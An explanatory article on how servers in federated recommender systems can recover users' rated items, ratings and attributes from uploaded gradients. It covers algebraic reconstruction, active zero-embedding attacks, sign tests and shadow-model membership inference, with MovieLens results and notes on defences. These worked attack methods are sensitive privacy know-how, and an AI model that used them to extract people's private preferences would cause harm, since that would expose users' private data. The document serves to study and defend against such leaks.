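# Privacy leakage from shared gradients in federated recommender systems, and the defences by encryption, secret sharing and fake ratings

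## How a federated recommender is trained and what the server sees

A recommender system predicts which films, songs, products or news stories a person will like. Most such systems learn from a central database of what every user watched, bought or rated. In a federated recommender, each user's ratings stay on their own phone or computer, which trains on them and sends a server only numerical corrections to a shared model. The server adds up the corrections from many devices and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

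These corrections are gradients, which specify how far and in which direction to change each model parameter to fit the user's data better. Because a device computes them from private data, a server that keeps them can often work out which items a user chose and how the user rated them. Researchers have proposed fake ratings, added noise, encryption and secret sharing as defences, but most of these reduce accuracy or require more computing time or bandwidth. The information a defence has to hide depends on the model and on the exact content of the messages.

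### Matrix factorisation

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's taste from the recorded choices of many people, without any description of the items. Its standard form, matrix factorisation, starts from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of the cells are empty. The model gives each user a short vector of numbers, the user embedding u, and each item a vector of the same length, the item embedding v. The predicted rating is the inner product u · v, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If u = (1, 2) and v = (0.5, 0.5), the predicted rating is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5.

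Nobody assigns a meaning to the entries. Training chooses all the vectors at once so as to make this quantity small, summed over the known ratings r:

(r − u · v)² + λ(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

The residual r − u · v is the true rating minus the predicted one. The term with λ is the regularisation, which penalises long vectors to keep the model from overfitting to a few ratings.

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings*, call matrix factorisation the most prevalent architecture in research on federated recommenders. The model is easy to split between device and server. Each user embedding describes one person and can stay on that user's device, but the item embeddings are shared, so the server has to collect contributions to them from all users.

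### One training round

Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues at Huawei's research centre in Helsinki published the first federated version of the method in *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System* (2019). A round of their algorithm runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current item embeddings to every device.
2. The device computes its user embedding from the downloaded item embeddings and its own data. With the item embeddings held fixed this is an ordinary regularised least-squares problem, so the device solves it exactly, in one step.
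3. For each item, the device computes a gradient.
4. The device uploads the gradients and keeps the user embedding and the raw data.
5. The server sums the gradients for each item over all users, adds the regularisation term, and moves the item embedding a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

Training takes many steps, and each step requires fresh gradients from every user. Ammad-ud-din and colleagues ran 20 passes of ten steps each on their real datasets, which means about 200 uploads from each user.

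Federated training barely reduced accuracy. On the MovieLens data, a public collection of 1,000,209 ratings that 6,040 users gave to 3,952 films, the precision of the top ten recommendations was 0.2993 for the federated model and 0.3008 for the same model trained centrally. The largest relative gap on any measure was 0.92 per cent. Ammad-ud-din and colleagues concluded that the method gives similar recommendations while "fully preserving the user's privacy". They argued that raw data never leaves the device and that the server can sum the gradients without reference to who sent them. But the server may still know who sent each gradient, and nothing in the protocol stops it from storing each upload before adding it to the rest. Chai, Wang and colleagues raised this objection within the year in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (2019), and proved that unencrypted gradients can reveal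 the ratings.

Later systems vary the round in small ways. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which the server samples devices for each round and weights each contribution by the amount of data behind it. A device may also return its updated item embeddings instead of gradients. This makes little difference to privacy, because the server sent out the old embeddings and can subtract them from the new ones.

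### What a gradient contains

Take one item that the user has rated. Only two parts of the training objective depend on its embedding v: the squared error (r − u · v)² and the penalty λ‖v‖². By the chain rule, the derivative of the squared error with respect to v is 2(r − u · v) times the derivative of the bracket, which is −u. The derivative of the penalty is 2λv. Together:

gradient = −2(r − u · v)u + 2λv

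The server knows λ, because it is a setting of the algorithm, and it knows v, because it sent v out. It can subtract the last term, where the device has included it at all; in the Helsinki algorithm the server adds that term itself. It can then divide by −2. What remains is

(r − u · v)u

that is, the residual times the user embedding: one private number multiplied by one private vector.

A small example will serve throughout. A user with u = (1, 2) has rated three items.

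| Item | Item embedding | Rating | Prediction | Residual | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | (2.5, 5) |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 3 | 2 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.4) | 2 | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) |

The gradients in the last column leave out the constant, the sign and the regularisation term, but they still move predictions towards the true ratings. For example, adding a fiftieth of (2.5, 5) to the embedding of item 1 gives (0.55, 0.6), which raises the prediction from 1.5 to 1.75, where the true rating is 4.

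The server receives three rows of numbers, each labelled with its item so that the server knows which embedding to change. Each row is a multiple of (1, 2), so it reveals the direction of the user embedding but not its length. The rows' relative sizes show that the model was two and a half times as far off on item 1 as on the other two. The server cannot read the ratings directly from these rows, since items 2 and 3 produce identical rows although the user gave one a 3 and the other a 2. Chai and colleagues recovered the ratings from the residuals by using the uploads of two successive rounds.

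### Explicit and implicit feedback

How many rows a device uploads depends on whether it trains on explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is ratings that people deliberately give, such as one to five stars, while implicit feedback is traces of behaviour such as clicks, plays and purchases. Zhang and colleagues tabulate 15 matrix factorisation systems, of which 11 use explicit feedback and four use implicit, and 24 neural-network systems, of which 14 use implicit.

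With explicit feedback, the squared error is summed over rated items only, because an unrated item has no true rating to compare with a prediction. Regularisation aside, an unrated item's gradient is therefore zero, and its row can be left out of the upload. An average MovieLens user has rated about 166 of the 3,952 films, so uploading only those rows cuts the message by some 96 per cent. For a catalogue of a million items with embeddings of 64 four-byte numbers, a full upload would be 256 megabytes per round. But uploading only the rated rows shows the server exactly which items the user has rated. Including the zero rows would not hide this, since the server could look for the rows that are not zero.

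Implicit feedback records only the items a user chose, so a model trained on it alone could fit the data perfectly by predicting "yes" for every item. Training therefore also needs examples of items the user did not choose, and there are two usual ways to supply them.

One approach is to count every unchosen item as a weak "no". Ammad-ud-din and colleagues set a preference p to 1 for items the user has interacted with and to 0 for all others. They also attach a confidence c = 1 + αr, where r records the interaction and α is a positive constant. An unwatched film (r = 0) has confidence 1, and a film watched once has confidence 1 + α. For each item, the device uploads c(p − u · v)u, which is again a residual times u, but weighted by c. This is almost never zero, so every user sends a row for every item. The rows for watched and unwatched films still differ. For example, with α = 1 and a prediction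 of 0.3, a film watched once yields 1.4u and an unwatched one −0.3u.

Negative sampling uses fewer resources. For each chosen item, the device draws a few unchosen ones at random, labels them 0, and trains on both. Its upload then covers both the chosen items and the negative samples. With four negatives for each chosen item, only a fifth of the uploaded rows belong to real choices, and the item IDs alone no longer show which ones. These systems often replace squared error with cross-entropy, a loss suited to yes-or-no outcomes. If the model turns u · v into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function, the item gradient keeps its form: (true label − predicted probability) times u.

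### The two secrets

A user thus needs to hide both the rated set, meaning the items they rated or interacted with, and the ratings they gave. Mi and colleagues trace leakage of the rated set to the user updating only some of the item embeddings, and leakage of the ratings to the size of those updates. Protecting one does not necessarily protect the other. In the example, a server that could read only the row labels would learn that the user had rated items 1, 2 and 3, but nothing about their ratings of 4, 3 and 2.

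For many items, the fact that a user rated them is more sensitive than the rating itself. Buying a book on divorce, for example, reveals more about the buyer than whether they gave it three stars or four. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare recommender, where a record of treatment for HIV is far more sensitive than a record of treatment for flu. Rare items tend to reveal more than popular ones, for the same reason that they say more about taste. Choices that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive attributes when combined. Chai and colleagues cite earlier studies that inferred age, relationship status, political views and sexual orientation from preference data. The same studies found that learned user embeddings can reveal such attributes, so the direction of u, which a single row discloses, can be sensitive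 too.

### Threat models

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker can do. Papers in this field usually assume an honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Chai and colleagues assume such a server and honest users. *Secure Federated Graph-Filtering for Recommender Systems* (2025) assumes that every party is honest-but-curious, and also requires that the aggregate computed from all users' data not leak sensitive information. It further assumes that no one drops out partway, which simplifies the cryptography but is unrealistic for phones.

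Privacy is harder to protect when the server colludes with some of the users. Those users can give the server whatever they hold, such as decryption keys, pieces of other people's messages, or their own gradients, which the server can subtract from a total. The recommender's operator can also do this without recruiting real users, by registering its own accounts. The number of colluding users a scheme tolerates is therefore a fair measure of its strength, and a scheme in which all users share one secret key tolerates none.

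Other designs divide the work between two servers run by separate organisations, so that neither alone sees anything useful. This protection fails if the two pool what they have. Chai and colleagues raised this objection to older schemes that relied on an outside provider of cryptographic services. They argued that such a provider is hard to find in practice, and that no protection remains if it colludes with the recommendation server.

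The strongest attacker considered here is a server that departs from the protocol. It might send different users different data, or include only one of them in a sum. Suppose it sends our example user item embeddings that are all zero. Every prediction is then zero, so every residual equals the rating, and if the device still holds u = (1, 2), it returns (4, 8), (3, 6) and (2, 4). Their sizes are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2, and on a scale of one to five whole stars, only the ratings 4, 3 and 2 fit.

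Many papers exclude this attacker. *Lossless and Privacy-Preserving Graph Convolution Network for Federated Item Recommendation* (2024) excludes it on the grounds that the server and users both gain more from following the protocol, and that the weaker assumption is often enough for recommenders, unlike medical or financial systems. That may be reasonable for film ratings, but it does not suit medical recommenders well, and at least one of the few federated systems in operation is medical.

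### Use in practice

There is little evidence that federated recommenders have been deployed. In *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) name two systems in real use. One supports a content recommendation application, and the other is a healthcare recommender that joins data from healthcare providers with data from mobile network operators, so it federates organisations rather than users' devices. Two years later, Mi and colleagues found that publications were increasing but concentrated on basic collaborative filtering, and judged that the neglect of more practical settings was severely limiting deployment.

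*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) describes a live film recommender, with a catalogue of 8,807 titles, that trained on 22 participants' own devices for 53 days in early 2026. The researchers believe it is among the first live deployments studied with users over time. The devices clipped their updates, added random noise, and sent them through a secure aggregation protocol, which reveals only the sum of many uploads to the server. Earlier work on federated recommendation relied mostly on offline data or simulation, often with old public datasets such as MovieLens, so published figures for leakage and for the drawbacks of preventing it seldom describe a running service.

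## Recovering ratings from the gradients of a matrix factorisation model

Under explicit feedback, only the rated items have non-zero rows in the gradient, so the server can see which items a user rated without any calculation. Adding the regularisation term to every row does not hide the rated items, because an unrated item's row is then exactly 2λv, which the server can compute and recognise.

According to *A federated graph neural network framework for privacy-preserving personalization* (2022), the first danger of uploading unprotected gradients is that the server "can directly recover the full user-item interaction history". This leak depends little on the details of the model. In *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (2026), items have binary codes instead of ordinary embeddings and the devices compute substitutes for gradients, but these are also non-zero only for items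 the user has interacted with. Text models have the same weakness. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* describes how training in federated text classification changes only the embeddings of words that occur in the local batch, so the changed rows show which words the user's texts contain.

Designers still keep the uploads sparse to save bandwidth. The saving matters more as the catalogue grows, because item embeddings then make up most of the model's size, as *SecEmb* (2025) notes.

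### One upload and whole-number ratings

The server can also recover the ratings from the numbers inside the rows. All of one user's rows are multiples of u, so the server can pick any vector w along this common direction and write u = aw, where a is a single unknown number.

Suppose the user has rated n items and each embedding has D entries. The server must recover n + D unknowns, which are the n ratings and the D entries of u. The upload contains n × D numbers, but because the rows are all multiples of one vector, only n + D − 1 of them are independent, one fewer than the number of unknowns.

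In the running example the rows are (2.5, 5), (1, 2) and (1, 2), and the server can take w = (1, 2). If u = a(1, 2), the residual for item 1 has to be 2.5/a, since only then does the product come out as (2.5, 5). The predicted rating is a(1, 2) · (0.5, 0.5) = 1.5a. The true rating is the residual plus the prediction, so the three ratings are:

- item 1: 2.5/a + 1.5a
- item 2: 1/a + 2a
- item 3: 1/a + a

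The user gives whole stars from 1 to 5. The second rating minus the third is a, so a must be a whole number. The third rating minus a is 1/a, so 1/a must be whole too. The only whole numbers with whole reciprocals are 1 and −1, and −1 makes all the ratings negative. So a = 1, and the user embedding (1, 2) and the ratings 4, 3 and 2 can be recovered from one upload.

The round numbers make this argument unusually short, but the same search works for any embeddings. If an item's row is s times w, and t is the inner product of w with the item's embedding, the rating is

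r = s/a + ta

For each possible rating r this is a quadratic equation in a with at most two solutions, so the five possible ratings leave at most ten candidates for a. For item 3, a rating of 1 is impossible, a rating of 2 requires a = 1, a rating of 3 requires 0.38 or 2.62, a rating of 4 requires 0.27 or 3.73, and a rating of 5 requires 0.21 or 4.79. The server tries each candidate on the other items and rejects any that gives a fractional rating. Here item 2 rules out every candidate except a = 1. A user who had rated only one item would be safer, because the server would have no other items to check the candidates against, but every user in the MovieLens data has rated at least 20 films.

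This is elementary algebra, but it depends on three assumptions. The device must compute all its rows from the same u, in one plain gradient step. The server must have the constants that multiply the rows, such as the factor of 2 and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The ratings must use a known scale of whole or half stars.

The grid is unnecessary if the device solves for u exactly, as it does in the Helsinki algorithm. At the minimum of the training objective, the derivative with respect to u is zero, which means that the residuals times the item embeddings add up to λu. Put s/a for each residual and aw for u, and the condition becomes

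(1/a) Σ s v = λaw

where the sum runs over the uploaded rows. Taking the inner product of both sides with w gives a² = Σ s t / (λ‖w‖²), and the server knows everything on the right. The regularisation term discourages long user embeddings, and in doing so it gives away how long this one is. With λ = 0 the condition would fit any value of a.

### Two uploads and arbitrary ratings

Many systems update the user vector u with a gradient step instead of solving for it. For these systems, Chai and colleagues showed how to recover ratings, even ones that aren't whole numbers, from the uploads of two successive rounds.

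1. Dividing one entry of a row by another cancels the residual and leaves the ratio of the matching entries of u. The server can therefore express the whole of u in terms of one unknown entry. This plays the part of a above.
2. Dividing a row's entry by the matching entry of u gives the residual.
3. The device's next user embedding depends only on the old one, the residuals and the item embeddings. The server can write it in terms of the same unknown.
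4. The user's rating of an item is the same in both rounds. The server writes the rating once from the first upload and once from the second, and sets the two expressions equal. This leaves one equation in one unknown.
5. Newton's method, which improves a guess repeatedly by following the slope of the curve, finds the solution numerically. The ratings then follow from the residuals and predictions.

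The link in step 3 is the gradient step for u. With learning rate γ it reads

new u = (1 − 2λγ)u + 2γ Σ (residual × item embedding)

The 2019 preprint leaves out both γ and the regularisation term, so a server that followed its formula would usually get the ratings wrong. The argument still holds because the server knows both constants, which are settings of the algorithm. Chai and colleagues restored them in the 2020 journal version, and Mai and Pang (2022) also include them in *PrivMVMF*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Mask*, set up the same equations for a system whose uploaded rows include the regularisation term. They found that the server's only unknowns are the ratings and the two versions of the user embedding, and that it can solve for them.

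The running example shows how the server can use the second upload to find a. Suppose λ = 0 and the device's step size is 2γ = 0.02. The residuals times the item embeddings sum to (2.45, 2.15), which moves u from (1, 2) to (1.049, 2.043). Suppose also that the embedding of item 1 has moved to (0.55, 0.6). The device's second row for item 1 is then about (2.305, 4.489). For any trial value of a, the server can calculate both versions of u and the rating of item 1 that each upload implies.

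| Trial value of a | Rating from the first upload | Rating from the second upload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 4.83 |
| 0.8 | 4.33 | 4.14 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.92 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 4.66 |

For positive a, the two ratings agree only at a = 1. They also agree at a = −1, but the server can discard that solution because both ratings are −4. Other users' gradients will also have changed the item embeddings, but the server knows both versions because it sent them out. Chai and colleagues assert that their equation has a real solution but do not prove that only one solution has positive ratings. In practice, a server could write the same equation for every rated item and keep the solution that fits them all.

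The derivation requires two successive uploads that the server can attribute to the same user. If the server samples only a few devices each round, a given user may not return for a long time, but this delay may not protect them much. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?*, attributed the failures of earlier reconstruction attacks on recommenders to too few constraints, because the attacker cannot see the user embedding. They added gradients from several training steps as further constraints, and the attack remained effective with gaps of up to 230 steps. It worked best early in training and worsened as the model converged, probably because the embeddings hardly change by then, so a second upload nearly repeats the first.

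In the journal version, Chai and colleagues also argued that ratings count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, because someone can link them to a person even when the name is missing. Federated training would then comply with the law only if the uploads leaked nothing private, and plain gradients leak private information.

### The attacks on MovieLens

Chai and colleagues proved that the leak exists but did not measure an attack. Mai and Pang measured one on the MovieLens ratings of 6,040 users, with embeddings of six numbers. They attacked a model that learns from ratings and four personal attributes (age, gender, occupation and the US region of the postcode), so that it can make recommendations to new users who have not rated anything. The model has an embedding for each attribute value, and for each one the device uploads a row equal to u multiplied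 by the error, which is the true value (1 or 0) minus the predicted value. These rows have the same form as the rows for films, so the server can solve for the attributes along with the ratings.

Mai and Pang varied whether the device solved for u in closed form or took a gradient step, and whether it uploaded rows for only the rated films or for all films. When it uploads rows for all films, an unrated film counts as a rating of 0 with a weight of 0.1. When the device solves for u in closed form, the server can write u in terms of the unknown ratings and attributes, which turns a single upload into a system of quadratic equations. When the device takes gradient steps, the server needs two uploads and solves for the entries of u first. In both cases they used standard numerical solvers, rounded the results to whole numbers and counted how many were right.

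| How the device updates u | Rows uploaded | Uploads used | Ratings correct | Attributes correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed form | Rated films | 1 | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Closed form | All films | 1 | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Gradient step | Rated films | 2 | 82.2% | 92.3% |
| Gradient step | All films | 2 | 81.8% | 84.7% |

The two results for rated films alone are strong evidence of leakage. The attack recovered 99.1 and 82.2 per cent of the ratings, while random guessing among five possible ratings would be right 20 per cent of the time. The lower figure is probably due more to the solvers than to any protection from gradient steps. On a trial sample of 100 users, four solvers recovered between 60 and 77 per cent of the ratings with gradient steps. With closed-form updates they recovered between 1 and 91 per cent, although all four solved the same equations. Mai and Pang also used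 only a fraction of the available equations, fixing one entry of the embedding or one film at random to match the number of equations to the number of unknowns.

The figures for all films are much harder to interpret. Mai and Pang's version of the dataset has 914,676 ratings across 6,040 users and 3,952 films, so about 96 per cent of the true entries are zero. If the score counts every film, as their definition implies, a server that always guessed "not rated" would be right 96 per cent of the time without using the gradients, while the attack is right only 87.9 per cent of the time. That corresponds to about 480 wrong entries per user, when the average user has rated only 151 films. Even if the attack recovered every real rating, false ones would outnumber them by about three to one. To judge the attack, one would need to know what share of the films it marked as rated were really rated,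 and what share of the real ratings it found.

The attribute scores have a similar weakness. Mai and Pang split age into seven groups and coded each as a separate yes-or-no value. Six of the seven values are "no" for every user, so answering "no" to all of them gets 86 per cent right. This matters little for the 99.9 per cent score, but the 84.7 per cent score is below that baseline, so it is hard to treat as evidence that the server learned anyone's age.

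Uploading all the rows does not protect the ratings, despite the weak scores. Two unrated items with embeddings (0.4, 0.3) and (1, 1), added to the running example, have predicted ratings of 1 and 3. With a true value of 0 and a weight of 0.1, their rows are (−0.1, −0.2) and (−0.3, −0.6). In the notation above, s is −0.1 and −0.3 and t is 1 and 3, so s/t is −0.1 for both. Every unrated item has this same ratio, because its row is always −0.1a²t times w. The three rated items have ratios of 1.67, 0.5 and 1. A server that computes s/t for the whole catalogue will find one value repeated thousands of times, from which it can calculate a. The items with other ratios are the rated ones, and the formula r = s/a + ta gives their ratings. The server needs only one upload, whichever way the device updates u.

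Mai and Pang's solvers did not use this structure. Mai and Pang suggested that the accuracy fell because an item's weight jumps from 0.1 to 1 as its rating rises above zero, and the solvers need smooth functions. They therefore replaced the jump with a smooth function, but it gives unrated films a weight of 0 where the devices used 0.1. This mismatch may have caused some of the errors.

Mai and Pang then tested whether noise would stop the attacks. Each device added random numbers to its gradients, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and whose scale, b, is the average size of the noise. They raised b from 0 to 2. To counter the noise, the attacker solved the equations several times, fixing different entries or films each time, and averaged the answers.

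With b below 0.5, the attack beat random guessing by more than 30 percentage points in all four settings. When devices uploaded only rated films, accuracy on ratings fell almost to random guessing by b = 2. With closed-form updates, accuracy on attributes fell below random guessing once b exceeded 1. When devices uploaded all films, accuracy stayed more than 50 points above random guessing over the whole range, and Mai and Pang found the attack effective up to b = 10. They concluded that including unrated films makes the attack more resilient to noise.

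There is good reason to expect this, because a server with 3,952 noisy multiples of u can average out more of the noise than a server with 151. But an attack that returned mostly zeros would also keep its score under any amount of noise, and comparing it with random guessing would not reveal the problem. The results for rated films are more reliable, and they suggest that small amounts of noise have little effect on this particular attack while larger amounts stop it.

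### When the server can determine the user embedding

A server that recovers u can predict the user's opinion of every item in the catalogue, including those the user has never rated. Ben London (2020) studied when a server can recover u in *PAC Identifiability in Federated Personalization*, a workshop paper from Amazon. The system he studied records only likes and dislikes, coded as +1 and −1, and predicts a like whenever u · v is positive. The length of u therefore does not affect the predictions. The server needs the direction of u and its sign, because replacing u with −u turns every like into a dislike.

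London borrowed his definition from learning theory, where "probably approximately correct" (PAC) describes a method that usually gives a nearly correct answer. A user is PAC identifiable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the server can produce an estimate of u whose predictions differ from the real u's on at most a fraction ε of the catalogue. This must hold for any ε and δ, with the number of exchanges with the device growing at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. If the device's own model is wrong about a fraction η of the user's tastes, the server's copy is wrong about at most a fraction ε + η of them.

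To prove that users can be identifiable in this sense, London used the active attack described earlier, in which the server sends item embeddings that are all zero, and had the server request a single update. The gradient for u is a multiple of the item embeddings, so it is zero and u does not change. The gradient for each item in the batch is the same multiple of u, except that its sign depends on whether the user liked the item. The server adds these gradients together. If the batch contains more dislikes than likes, the sum points in a known direction relative to u, which lets the server identify the user.

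The attack thus depends on knowing which way the user leans. London assumes that people like fewer than half of the items in their data, which he considers natural for a catalogue of millions. Random batches may still contain a majority of likes by chance, so the server repeats the request. If p is the share of items the user likes and B is the batch size, it needs at most about

2 ln(1/δ) / (B(1 − 2p)²)

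rounds. With batches of ten and 99 per cent certainty, this comes to three rounds for a user who likes a fifth of the items and 24 rounds for one who likes two fifths. People with selective tastes are the easiest to identify, and London points out that distinctive preferences may also say the most about them.

He then let the device add Gaussian noise to each changed row. The attack still works, because the noise has a mean of zero and averages out over repeated requests. The number of rounds the attack needs grows with the variance of the noise, so once noise is the main obstacle, doubling its standard deviation quadruples the number of rounds. A device that makes one full pass over its data in each round is easier to attack than one that draws random batches, because its balance of likes and dislikes is the same every time.

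London proves theorems about a deliberately crude attack but reports no experiments. He acknowledges that a device could easily detect the attack, since a model whose item embeddings are all zero looks nothing like a real one. The theorems still show that keeping u on the device does not guarantee its privacy. They also show a limitation of Mai and Pang's noise test, which gave the attacker one or two uploads, whereas a real server may collect hundreds from each user.

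### Conditions that break the algebra

Any training rule that changes only the rows of rated items reveals which items a user rated. Recovering the ratings themselves also depends on each of those rows' gradients being exactly one residual times one user vector u.

This recovery becomes less accurate when a device takes several local steps between uploads. FedAvg, the most widely used algorithm in federated learning, lets each device train for a while and upload the accumulated change. Suppose the example device takes two steps before it uploads. Its row for item 1 is then 2.5 times the old u plus about 2.197 times the new u. The second entry of that row is 1.9749 times the first, and for item 2 the ratio is 1.9756, whereas both ratios were exactly 2 after a single step. The rows are no longer parallel and the equations above no longer hold exactly, but the rows still give the direction of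 u closely. A larger learning rate or more steps would increase the error.

Attackers are adapting to uploads that combine several training steps. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the established methods for reconstructing data from gradients were designed mainly for single steps. Its method, which is for federated learning in general, treats the upload as the sum of all the gradients along the path the model took during training on the device, and approximates that sum from the gradients at several points on the path.

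Adaptive optimisers can also break the link between the rows and u, depending on where they run. An optimiser such as Adam rescales each entry of a gradient according to the size of past gradients for that entry. Its first step makes all the changes equally large, so the row (2.5, 5) would become two equal numbers and reveal only the signs of the entries. This hides the direction of u if the device runs Adam on the item embeddings and uploads the result. In Mai and Pang's system, the server runs Adam after receiving the raw gradients, so it protects nothing. If a device used Adam only to update its own u, that would change the link between successive rounds that Chai and colleagues rely on, but the one-upload search over whole-number ratings would still work.

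Ratings are hardest to recover when the scoring function is a neural network. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) writes the predicted score as Ψ(u, v), where Ψ is the inner product in matrix factorisation and a neural network in deep models. The derivative of a network's output with respect to v depends on v itself and on the network's weights, so the gradient rows for different items point in different directions and the server cannot simply divide one entry by another. However, the gradients of the network's weights give an attacker additional information.

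An attacker can also search for u instead of solving for it, which avoids having to invert the scoring function. Zhang and Song (2023), in *A New Reconstruction Attack*, let an honest-but-curious server train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into candidate user embeddings. The server computes the gradients that each candidate would have produced, compares them with the victim's real upload, and adjusts the generator to shrink the difference.

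## Inferring which uploaded items a user really chose, and the effect of added noise

A recommender that trains on clicks, plays or purchases mixes negative samples into each upload, so the upload covers more items than the user chose. Some designers treat this mixing as a defence. In *Cluster-Enhanced Federated Graph Neural Network for Recommendation* (2024), the device uploads random gradients for some unchosen items alongside the real gradients, to make the user's true history hard to pick out. This works only if the server cannot tell which gradients belong to chosen items. In the simplest models, the server can tell from the signs of the gradients.

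### The sign test

In a matrix factorisation model trained with cross-entropy, the gradient for an item is (p − label)u, where u is the user's vector, p is the predicted probability, and the label is 1 for a chosen item and 0 for a negative sample. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the gradient is a negative multiple of u for chosen items and a positive multiple for negative samples, so the two kinds of gradient point in opposite directions.

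Suppose the user with u = (1, 2) has chosen item 1, and the device has drawn four negative samples. As in the earlier tables, the rows have the opposite sign to the gradient.

| Item | Item embedding | Label | Predicted probability | Row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.82 | (0.18, 0.36) |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0 | 0.73 | (−0.73, −1.46) |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.95 | (−0.95, −1.91) |
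| 6 | (−0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 0.48 | (−0.48, −0.95) |
| 7 | (0.1, −0.6) | 0 | 0.25 | (−0.25, −0.50) |

The server does not have u, so it cannot identify the chosen items from the directions alone. But it set the sampling ratio at four negative samples per chosen item. Item 1's row points one way and the other four rows point the opposite way, so item 1 is the chosen one. The test needs a single upload and no training.

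The test needs groups of unequal size. If u became −u and every label were reversed, each probability p would become 1 − p, each residual would change sign, and the rows would stay the same. Later rounds would not resolve the ambiguity, because the update to the user embedding would also change sign. With one negative sample for each chosen item, the server would therefore need outside information, such as which items are popular, or would need to track which items recur.

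Random gradients for the unchosen items give little protection in this model. The real rows all lie on the line through u, and if the device draws each entry independently, a fake row will almost never lie on that line, so the server can discard it. In a graph neural network, the kind of model the 2024 paper proposes the method for, the real rows are not exactly parallel, so the server would distinguish them from fake rows less reliably.

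With squared error the test is approximate, because predictions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example, the prediction for item 1 is 1.5, so its residual is −0.5 although the user chose it. Items 6 and 7 have predictions of −0.1 and −1.1, so their residuals are positive although the user did not choose them. The server would then treat the smaller group, items 6 and 7, as the chosen items and be wrong about both. A reasonably trained model makes few errors this large. The server can also use the ratio s/t from the previous section, which is −1 for all four negative samples here and −0.33 for item 1.

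The test becomes unreliable when a neural network computes the score, because the rows for different items are then no longer multiples of one vector. Training for many local epochs also makes the result less clear, but the two groups of rows still point in roughly opposite directions as long as the direction of u changes only slightly.

### Guessing the labels and checking the guess

*Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that doesn't depend on the form of the gradient. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular record, in this case one user's interaction with one item. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that has each user's uploaded item embeddings, the learning rate and the sampling ratio.

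The attack is based on an observation about retraining a device's model. A second model is trained on the device's data, starting from the same item embeddings as the original but a different random user embedding. A third is then trained with one item's label reversed. That item's embedding is usually closer to the original in the second model than in the third. When Yuan and colleagues gave the server all the other labels, it could use this comparison to identify the remaining label with an accuracy of 80 to 99.9 per cent, depending on the model and dataset.

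A real server does not have the other labels, so the attack starts from random ones and corrects them:

1. The server compares the upload with the embeddings it sent out, and lists the items that changed.
2. It labels a random selection of these as chosen, in the proportion that the sampling ratio implies, and the rest as unchosen.
3. It trains a shadow model, a copy of the device's model, on the guessed labels.
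4. For each item, it measures the distance between the embedding in the shadow model and the one in the upload. It treats the fifth of the items with the smallest distances as correctly guessed, and fixes their labels.
5. It guesses the remaining labels again and repeats the process until it has found the expected number of chosen items.

The random start works because most labels are negative. With four negatives for each chosen item, randomly assigning labels in that proportion gets about 68 per cent of them right, so the first shadow model already resembles the real one.

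Yuan and colleagues tested two systems. Fed-NCF (neural collaborative filtering) feeds the user and item embeddings into a three-layer network. Fed-LightGCN first mixes each embedding with those of its neighbours in a graph of users and items, although each device has only its own part of the graph. Both use embeddings of 64 numbers, and each device trains for 20 local epochs before it uploads. The datasets were MovieLens-100K (943 users with an average of 106 interactions), Steam-200K (3,753 gamers, average 31) and Amazon Cell Phone (13,174 customers, average 8).

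The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of items named by the attack that the user really chose) with recall (the share of the user's chosen items that the attack named).

| System | Attack | MovieLens | Steam | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either | Random guessing | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fed-NCF | Clustering | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fed-NCF | Shadow model | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
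| Fed-LightGCN | Clustering | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Fed-LightGCN | Shadow model | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The clustering attack splits the uploaded embeddings into two groups and assumes the user chose the items in the more compact one. It does little better than guessing, and on one dataset it does worse.

The attack selects about as many items as the user chose, so precision and recall are nearly equal, and an F1 of 0.59 means about 59 per cent of the selected items are right. For an average MovieLens user with 106 films, the server would correctly identify about 63 and wrongly select about 43 others. This is a serious leak, but well short of a full history. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, say the attack is over 90 per cent accurate, but that figure seems to match the preliminary test, in which the server had all the other labels.

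The attack can also score higher than the table shows. When the server fixed a tenth of the labels in each pass instead of a fifth, F1 on Fed-NCF with MovieLens rose to nearly 0.8, though the attack needed more passes. In most cases, the attack also improved when the server knew which items were most popular.

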